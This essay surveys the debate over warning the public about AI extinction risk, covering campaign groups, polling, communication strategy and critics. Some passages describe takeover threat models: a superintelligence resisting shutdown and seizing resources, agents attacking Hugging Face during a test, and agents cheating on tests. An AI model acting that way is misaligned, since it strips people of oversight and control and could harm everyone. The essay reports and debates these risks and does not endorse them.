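1. Superintelligence could kill everyone, and companies may build it within years.
2. No company or country can prevent that by stopping alone.
3. Governments will restrain a rich industry only under pressure.
4. Voters will apply that pressure only if they know their lives are at stake.
5. Softened warnings lead to measures too weak for the danger.

The first claim is about AI, the second is about competition between companies and between countries, and the last three are about politics. Somebody could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares believe about the technology and still think the two should talk privately to officials instead of warning the public.

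### The danger itself

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that nobody writes a model's goals. Training rewards useful behaviour, and a system may end up with aims that merely happened to produce that behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. People can notice an AI system's odd aims and retrain it while it is weaker than they are. A superintelligence with odd aims would have reason to stop anyone switching it off and to take the energy and materials that people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. Its makers would not be able to try again.

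*March to Stop Superintelligence*, the book's campaign page, applies this claim to any group anywhere that uses "anything remotely like current techniques" and denies exaggerating for effect. The other campaigners mostly speak of a risk. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a Future of Life Institute press release (Hardin, 2026), says leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years, while Shapira (2026) forecasts "a few years". The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do serious things their developers never intended, but agents that cheat on a test are a long way from a system that could kill everyone.

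Even a 5% chance of everyone dying would be reason enough to warn the public, but it would not justify telling people that everyone will die. Soares's own rule is that people should say what they believe, so a researcher who thinks the chance is 5% should say 5%.

### Competition and political pressure

According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the country in the lead gains economic and strategic power. People inside the companies may therefore carry on even if they understand the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if one country banned the work, researchers elsewhere would continue it, so they want an international treaty. PauseAI also sees a possible shortcut, because a halt at any one of three companies would halt the industry. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train large models, TSMC makes them, and TSMC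 depends on machines from ASML.

PauseAI's fullest account of the claim about governments is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes. They imagine an expert giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing on extinction. She mostly believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and no voter has written to her about it. The real example behind the story is weak evidence. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support, which may have been her exact position or a polite refusal.

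Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, has a better explanation of why politicians keep their worries about extinction private. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep clients, but one who loses money alone takes all the blame. A politician who talks about extinction while it still sounds eccentric runs the same risk as the second manager, and that risk is smaller when many voters are visibly worried.

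Governments don't always need public pressure to restrict a technology. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but reply that the incentives to continue are much greater in AI. That is fair, but it also weakens the precedents campaigners cite, because none of them involved governments giving up something that investors expected to transform the whole economy. PauseAI cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, and the book's campaign page cites very large nuclear warheads and some bioweapons.

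Some campaigners defend plain warnings for reasons that would hold even if the warnings changed nothing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the institute's press release that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed. If people have a right to hear about a threat to their lives, they have it even if they do nothing in response.

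### Softened warnings

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that cautious wording has probably done harm. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose strong rules. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, and that a milder version might have become law.

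Soares drew the opposite lesson. He asks why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose annual paperwork. Listeners who notice the mismatch may suspect a hidden motive. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, neither of whom seemed to think the subject was extinction. Cruz called for competition with China instead of "artificial roadblocks", and Vance said that regulation would entrench the big technology companies.

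Soares admits that he and his friend each read the story as confirming what they already thought. Cruz's and Vance's views are also weak evidence of why SB 1047 failed, since neither had a vote on a California bill. The response to the book before publication is better evidence. Soares recalls asking seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Even the friend was surprised, but pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025.

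But praising a book is much easier than voting for a ban, and when Soares wrote, the members of Congress who admired the book in private would not endorse it in public. Some powerful people were willing to hear the blunt message, but politicians still thought it risky to repeat. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observes that blunt and cautious advocates each think the message they sincerely believe is also the better publicity. That coincidence is a good reason to look for evidence beyond either side's anecdotes.

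### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its first big open letter on the subject, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Outside experts and the laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and the total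 later reached 31,810.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers said they wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They asked for no particular measure, which probably made it easier for the chief executives to sign.

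Public talk of extinction then died down, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Soares. Its introduction also credits the pause letter to more than 30,000 "experts", although the institute invited anyone to sign.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a third statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably". Hinton and Bengio signed again. The signatories also included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest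 group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

This broad group signed for different reasons. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists several concerns, starting with people becoming economically obsolete and ending with extinction. When the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained why he signed, he mainly attacked companies that make money by serving ads to "slop junkies". By Soares's standard, the 2025 statement was gentler about the danger than the 2023 sentence, but it bluntly stated a remedy, which the earlier sentence lacked.

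The institute released its Bryson Gillette poll with the statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development, but the other 95% would include anyone who had no opinion. The poll also found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe, which is a much better guide to support for the statement.

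### Four ideas of what is missing

All these campaigners want a better-informed public, but they disagree about which link between a warning and a law is broken.

ControlAI thinks most people haven't heard about the risk of extinction from AI. Alfour (2026) makes this claim about both the public and policymakers in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, and criticises other organisations for worrying about respectability as though the difficulty were persuading people. He devised the strategy in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which is to draft policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone involved in the democratic process and ask them to take a position. Staff brief legislators, and constituents write to them.

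ControlAI (2026) reports that about half the British lawmakers it briefs later support its campaign, and that more than 110 now do. It also reports that more than 30,000 people have sent over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. That is about five messages each, so the number of people is the better measure of public pressure. These are ControlAI's own figures, and a lawmaker can support a campaign without voting for any legislation.

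Shapira thinks nearly the opposite, that the average person will already tell a pollster AI extinction is a serious threat, then go back to ordinary life. He calls this the "urgency gap", and he wants extinction to become people's "main voting issue". He says he would almost like to "fearmonger a little bit". Talking to Tristan Harris about the documentary *The AI Doc*, Shapira described viewers who agree with everything but whose concern then "dissipates". The Argument's poll supports him, since few of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a priority. ControlAI could answer that voters can call extinction likely without understanding why it might happen.

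PauseAI believes people are already concerned but nobody has organised them. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, a clumsy letter still counts because it comes from a voter who made the effort to write. They also cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who knew other participants were more likely to go. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers to recruit and train others, and hopes to have a movement ready when some shocking event makes a pause politically possible.

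It is still small. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people, which da Rui and Fournes call a record for AI safety. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The group keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction, but that might be harder if the movement grows.

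MIRI and the Future of Life Institute focus more on making the subject respectable. The institute says its 2025 statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of opposition. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. When admirals and Nobel laureates sign the statement, a senator who already fears superintelligence learns that her colleagues know such people fear it too.

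The book serves a similar purpose. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025), and Soares has since spent much of his time on interviews and debates. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed a public debate with Soares and five other panellists by endorsing a treaty banning superintelligence. A clip from Soares's talk at Harvard spread widely on TikTok.

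### Despair, and what people can do about it

Telling people that they may all soon die could leave them too hopeless to act. Theusch, the truck driver, already felt that he could do nothing to control AI. Da Rui and Fournes take fatalism seriously because they think it is self-fulfilling, since nobody will try to stop the race if enough people believe it can't be stopped. They propose giving people a specific task and other people to do it with.

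This answer fits Kim Witte's 1992 theory that frightened people try to reduce a danger if they think they can do something that works, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. A task therefore has to seem useful as well as easy. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then left the first meeting "confused and demoralised" after a staff member claimed no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer's chapter now shares sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer to meetings.

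Most of the things people can do to help are small, as ControlAI's *How You Can Help*, PauseAI's *Take action* and the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* show.

| Campaigner | What people are asked to do |
|---|---|
| ControlAI | Email, write to or call a legislator (one to three minutes); do a five-minute task each week |
| PauseAI | Email and meet politicians, protest, hand out flyers, talk to friends |
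| Future of Life Institute | Sign the statement; send Congress a ready-made message, edited if they wish |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Read the book and pass it on; pledge to march in Washington |
| Shapira | Treat extinction as their main voting issue; donate to the show |

The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge to join it, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a small march can send the wrong message. PauseAI disagrees and reports that even small protests can get very good press coverage. At one point the campaign page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. The threshold spares the campaign an embarrassing turnout, but people who have pledged must wait, possibly for years, for something to do.

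The short tasks, such as sending a ready-made email, have a different weakness. They are easy, but the same campaigners say survival depends on a treaty between the world's major powers, and anyone who takes that seriously may well wonder whether one email can help.

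## The case for starting with everyday harms, and the case for persuading officials first

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), Philip Trippenbach and his three co-authors advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children and relationships. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies public opinion on AI and tries to change it; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to work on AI, but they doubt such warnings will move most other people. Others who worry about catastrophe want experts to persuade officials and companies instead of building a public movement, because they fear a mass campaign would spoil that work.

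### Why talk of extinction might not move people

The case for starting with everyday harms begins with terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people who think about their own death hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and try to play down or avoid whatever reminded them of it. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then lose it, because dismissing the message makes them feel safer.

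The evidence for the theory is weaker than this suggests. Richard Klein and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than a dozen laboratories had repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments without finding the effect. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to warnings about AI. In their test of 18 messages, extinction ranked last of six themes, but people may pass over such messages because they find extinction unlikely, whether or not the messages make them think of death.

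People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's abilities double every four months. After two years, or six doublings, they would be 64 times as great, but someone who expects the same increase every four months would predict only seven times as great. This may be why a forecast of superintelligence within a few years sounds far-fetched, but it should make a forecast of mass unemployment sound far-fetched too. It is therefore a reason to talk about harm that has already happened, whatever the subject.

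The argument from personal experience is stronger. Psychologists found in 1977 that people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them, and later research extended this to other kinds of information. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so most people can compare it only with films, as Theusch, the truck driver, did with *Terminator*, and this makes it seem like fiction. But any parent can imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the strong public response to the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose death led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot.

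They also discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it implies that an abstract danger becomes easier to imagine once something like it has happened. Eight months after their paper came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a real event to point to, though few people could picture themselves as its victim.

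### Two audiences in five countries

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 60% were worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their children would form a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

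These levels of worry don't by themselves favour starting with everyday harms, because Trippenbach and colleagues also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. They argue instead that most people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less secure, so a campaign can reach them through problems they already rank highly.

AI may have risen in the rankings since. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, June 2026). That placed it ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years probably favours AI, though, because many people think most of its effects are still to come.

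In *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the Seismic Foundation also looked for the people whom campaigners could most easily persuade to act. Survey respondents saw fifteen pairs of opposing statements and marked where they stood between the two statements in each pair. The analysts combined correlated answers into a smaller number of scales, then used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar positions. Trippenbach and colleagues identified the five groups closest to taking civic action and concentrated on two of them.

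| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Who they are | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs; keen users of AI | More affluent, slightly older and socially progressive; prefer traditional television news |
| How they take part in politics | Protest and take other civic action much more than average | Vote in high numbers and sign petitions |
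| What worries them | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations, and AI making decisions in warfare (57%) and politics (54%) |

The algorithm puts each person in the group that fits best, even if another fits almost as well, so the group sizes are less precise than their decimal places imply. The World Guardians are also an odd audience for a campaign about everyday harms, because many already worry about AI in warfare and might listen to a warning about catastrophe too.

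Neither group contains the people who worry most. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average in the survey, but Seismic chose its groups partly for their readiness to act. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American political advocacy group, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that campaigners should instead start with the people AI affects most, because they will fight hardest. Seismic's approach is probably better for collecting petition signatures quickly, but McCoy's might produce campaigners who are still active two years later.

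In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Both arguments have to deal with this finding, because it suggests that worry about work can fail to become a political demand, as worry about extinction does.

### From protecting children to preventing catastrophe

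If the campaign succeeds and millions of parents demand action, a legislature could satisfy most of them with age checks, parental controls and a ban on romantic chatbots for children. It could offer worried workers retraining and better unemployment pay. AI companies could obey these laws and keep building more powerful models as fast as before.

Weak laws might reduce the demand for strong ones. In 1995, Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat after finding that Americans' support for more government spending tended to fall when spending rose. If opinion on AI works the same way, a law on chatbots and children could leave voters feeling that the government had dealt with AI.

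Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at this point, but they argue that the same public anger can lead to broader rules if campaigners ask for them. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, a government could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect employees who report problems. An agency set up to enforce these rules would have expert staff and legal powers that it could later use against other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into environmental policy, though they offer the comparison as a guide to thinking rather than a prediction.

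Of these rules, liability and whistleblower protection would carry over better than tests, because they don't depend on anyone knowing in advance what will go wrong. A test of how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager reveals little about whether it could help someone make a weapon. The timing of tests also matters. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a law that applied only when a company released a model to the public might not have prevented it.

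It is harder to see how concern about jobs would lead people to demand safety. Trippenbach and colleagues use suicide as their example, although jobs did best in their message test. An AI system that always obeyed its owners could put just as many people out of work as one that didn't, so voters who fear unemployment have no particular reason to demand that companies keep their systems under control. They might demand slower AI development, which could reduce both dangers, but they might also settle for a share of the profits.

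The environmental comparison has a similar weakness. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says climate groups can use very different tactics because they share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. People who complain about AI have no such common goal. A screenwriter who wants to protect her work from chatbots, a family that opposes a data centre and a researcher who fears superintelligence could each win without helping the other two.

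### The case for experts

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks that attempts to build a popular movement will probably do more harm than good. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, but the rules that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology. His example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which demanded a pause on anything more capable than GPT-4. He says that demand would be unworkable by 2025.

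Movements can change their demands if supporters have a way to measure progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, but there is no such count for a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects supporters to cling to old demands or drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as hostility to large companies. They may also see it as a victory if a company stops releasing its best models but keeps using them internally, even though this may make the danger worse.

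Leicht also worries that AI safety experts would lose credibility if they shared a name and funders with protesters. He thinks officials listen to the experts because they seem careful and well informed, and would stop telling the two groups apart. An extreme case came in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer, the 20-year-old whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer draws nearly the opposite lesson to Leicht, arguing that political organising gives angry people something better to do.

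Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to distrust confident warnings after making one. In 2019 he worked at OpenAI, which announced an early language model, GPT-2, but at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In *GPT-2 five years later* (Clark, 2024), he writes that all these misuses occurred, but mostly with much better models, much later and with less effect than he had expected. Critics had dismissed the warning as marketing or naivety. The restriction couldn't have lasted anyway, since by his rough estimate a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 cost about $500 five years later.

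Clark concluded that experts can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when. Strict laws based on their forecasts may therefore not fit the danger, and governments rarely give up powers once they have them. In 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to require licences for AI development or to pause it worldwide. He preferred policies that would be useful however fast AI improved, above all having governments and independent bodies measure what models can do. He had lobbied for more money for NIST, the American agency that develops technical standards. His preferences suit a company that sells AI models, so his argument deserves careful checking, but the GPT-2 story reflects badly on his own side.

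Persuading officials is difficult too. *Eschatological AI Policy* (Clark, 2025) describes a hypothetical senior official who starts the day worrying about a war in Europe, inflation and terrorist plots. A young expert then tells her that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everyone will die unless she acts. If she consults other experts, some will say that AI is mostly hype and others that she should leave it alone. Every option has drawbacks. Export controls anger a huge industry, a new agency takes staff or money from something else, and companies can assign far more people than she can to negotiating a voluntary agreement. If she prevents a catastrophe, most voters will never know about it.

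Experts can make it easier for an official to learn about AI by giving her clear tests and well-drafted rules. But they can't reward her at the next election, and da Rui and Fournes want a movement to solve that problem.

Fear of political division is another reason for caution. Transformer quotes Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who favours a mass movement but says campaigners must at all costs keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. Starting with everyday harms could divide Democrats and Republicans more than warning about extinction would, since they were further apart on inequality than on extinction in ABC's poll. Harm to children may be an exception, because Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as a concern of both parties.

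### Whether publicity speeds up the race

Some people in AI safety used to avoid publicity because they feared, with some reason, that talk of superintelligence would make others want to build it. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the danger to a wide audience and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In a smaller case, Clark says, other groups built and released similar models after OpenAI held back GPT-2, and he suspects they were partly trying to prove OpenAI wrong.

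A warning that a technology could overpower humanity also implies that it will be extremely powerful, and an investor or a general may hear only that part. But OpenAI's founders might well have started a laboratory without Bostrom's book, and investors who have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI would hardly learn of its potential from one more podcast. Governments may still have more to learn, and if so, private briefings are risky too, because a defence minister who is told in confidence that superintelligence is close could do more to speed up the race than a million podcast listeners.

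### When industry pushes back

Quiet influence has sometimes worked. Transformer credits it with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU later postponed parts of its act. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including AI investors and executives. McCoy argues against Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups with organised supporters will decide what the law contains.

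Research on public opinion gives McCoy some support. Paul Burstein's 2003 review of the evidence found that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, especially on issues that people consider important. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay in several countries. He found that managers usually got their way while voters paid little attention, but had more difficulty once voters took an interest. This would explain why experts could win rules on AI in 2023, before the industry had organised against them, but had trouble keeping them later. In the American case, a change of president explains at least as much. However, voters rarely settle technical details. They may force a legislature to require audits, but somebody still has to write the standard that the auditors apply.

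Leicht accepts that public opinion matters. His favourite example is the summer of 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because opposition to the ban, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, looked like genuine popular feeling. He also thinks that evidence of a funded movement behind it would have made it easy to dismiss. He would therefore support separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. His position is close to that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite him with approval. But they want campaigners to link each everyday harm to wider regulation, while he would keep the narrow groups from looking like part of an AI safety campaign. His approach makes it harder for those groups to ask for rules aimed at preventing catastrophe.

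Clark has put more emphasis on engaging the public since his 2024 essay. In a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he said that experts should tell "far more people" what worries them and listen more to other people's worries. He expects a crisis, and thinks that public alarm will then give officials "air cover" for more ambitious measures. Until then, he wants people to force companies to publish information about whatever worries the public: economic data if people fear for their jobs, monitoring of chatbots if they fear for their children, and details of how AI systems misbehave if they fear losing control of them. People will demand those details only if they have heard of the danger, so his plan still depends on somebody telling them about it.

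## The case that extinction warnings mislead the public

Clark and Leicht disagree with the campaigners about whom to tell, but they all think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others think talk of extinction gives the public a false picture of AI, for two nearly opposite reasons. Critics of hype say it makes AI companies' products seem all-powerful and distracts from the harm those companies already do. Critics of panic say it will frighten governments into delaying a technology that could make people healthier and richer. Most critics of hype want tighter control of the companies, while most critics of panic want governments to leave them alone.

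### Warnings as advertising

Days after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, published a reply with two colleagues. They had earlier called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string likely words together without understanding them. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks on AI-generated material, but thought fearmongering about powerful digital minds overshadowed these proposals. In their view, the harm comes from what people and companies do, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and art to train models, and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what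 their products do.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, had already named the wider habit "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. A company claims its product will transform society. A critic accepts the claim without checking it and warns that the transformation will be terrible, which helps spread the company's sales pitch. Some critics of social media, for example, believed what the platforms told advertisers about their power to influence users. Vinsel wants researchers to find out what a technology actually does and to spend more time on ordinary problems people already have.

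Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take AI's potential more seriously than Bender and Gebru do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example by improving cyber defences. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

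Ed Zitron, who put the chance of extinction from AI at zero on *The Diary of a CEO*, thinks AI products are unreliable and the companies' finances are unsound. He wants journalists to examine the companies' accounts and the authorities to hold executives responsible. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he rejects the extinction story, but he would disagree with them about whether AI will matter much in twenty years.

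*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects further complaints of this kind. Some critics say wealthy researchers worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them. They also say the subject has taken money and officials' time from people already hurt by biased software. People who worry about extinction dispute that they have taken more than their share, and reply that fixing biased software while ignoring a threat to everyone is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues find that the two sides support many of the same policies, and that one of their deepest disagreements is about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

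That disagreement matters a great deal for the complaint about distraction. Any time legislators spend on loss of control is wasted if it is practically impossible, but if it has a 5% chance of happening, some of that time is well spent even if other problems get less. The complaint also depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to another, and an experiment with news headlines found no sign of this among readers. Legislators and funders might still be distracted, because their hours and budgets are fixed.

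### Warnings as a panic

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, made the best-known case against the warnings in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because software is not alive and has no motives. He compared supporters of regulation to the Baptists who backed Prohibition in 1920s America because they thought alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers who made money selling it illegally. He argued that sincere people win new rules on AI, which large companies then use to keep out smaller competitors. He wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they can, and governments to leave open-source AI alone.

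In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen added that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI system could have prevented a form of murder. Andrew McAfee made a milder version of this argument to Bartlett's audience with his figures on road deaths. The argument is serious because people die when a cure is delayed, even though nobody can name them.

How strongly this argument counts against a pause depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, with invented figures, that better AI would save 10 million lives a year and that a pause delayed it by one year. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who expects it to cut the chance by a whole point should therefore support it, but not someone who thinks extinction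 is practically impossible. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further. The argument also assumes that a pause would stop the useful systems, but a ban like Yampolskiy's would allow systems built for single tasks, which could include self-driving cars.

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, traces the warnings to two overlapping movements. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning and gather on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky made his name. Effective altruists try to work out where charitable money does the most good. She says three donors are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk: Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency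 executive later convicted of fraud. She adds that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

Weiss-Blatt also blames commercial pressure on newsrooms. A Guardian journalist told his followers in 2023 that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Her recommendations are moderate. She wants reporters to give more space to people between the two extremes, and to explain who is issuing a warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. Those are good questions to ask about anyone who makes a sweeping forecast. Her account of the coverage is less convincing for later years, since Allaham and colleagues found that socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage between 2022 and 2024.

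She is harsher about the proposed remedies, which she considers authoritarian. Her list includes computer surveillance, a ban on private commercial AI, and making developers liable for harm. But liability should not be grouped with a ban, which would end an industry. Many ordinary industries are already liable for the harm their products do, and Bender and Gebru want AI companies to be responsible for theirs.

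President Trump and his advisers go further and suggest that the alarm is deliberate. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a host of the *All-In* podcast, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the reaction to Coxon's resignation in September was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming election and competition from open-source AI. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigation into his links with Russia. He claimed that the people behind it would turn out to be working against American interests, as Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reports. He wants to build the data centres and keep the lead over China, and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

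Some of Trump's own side disliked the word "doomers". The conservative commentator in PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) called it unhelpful and recalled that exploding boilers killed many steamboat passengers before Congress passed a safety law in 1852. He did not want to stop AI, but thought the government should listen to warnings and slow down where that was prudent.

### Motives are a separate question

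Critics of hype and critics of panic both tend to combine three claims that each need their own evidence: that extinction is unlikely, that the people warning of it have something to gain, and that public attention to it does harm. For instance, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said in a statement quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* that we can't trust what self-interested billionaires say about AI, but should believe them when they say it is dangerous.

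A warning from someone who gains by giving it can be worthless as evidence of danger, but that doesn't make it evidence of safety. Suppose an AI executive would warn of extinction whatever he believed, because it makes his company sound important. We then learn nothing from his warning, and our estimate of the risk should stay what it was before he spoke, whether that was 1% or 20%. An argument that the risk is low has to be about AI itself, rather than the motives of the people who warn about it.

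Almost everyone in this dispute also has an interest in it, whichever side they take. Andreessen profits if AI companies grow, and his firm has helped to fund the industry's election spending. Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Campaigners against extinction need donors who fear it. Having an interest can't prove someone wrong, because people who contradict each other both have one.

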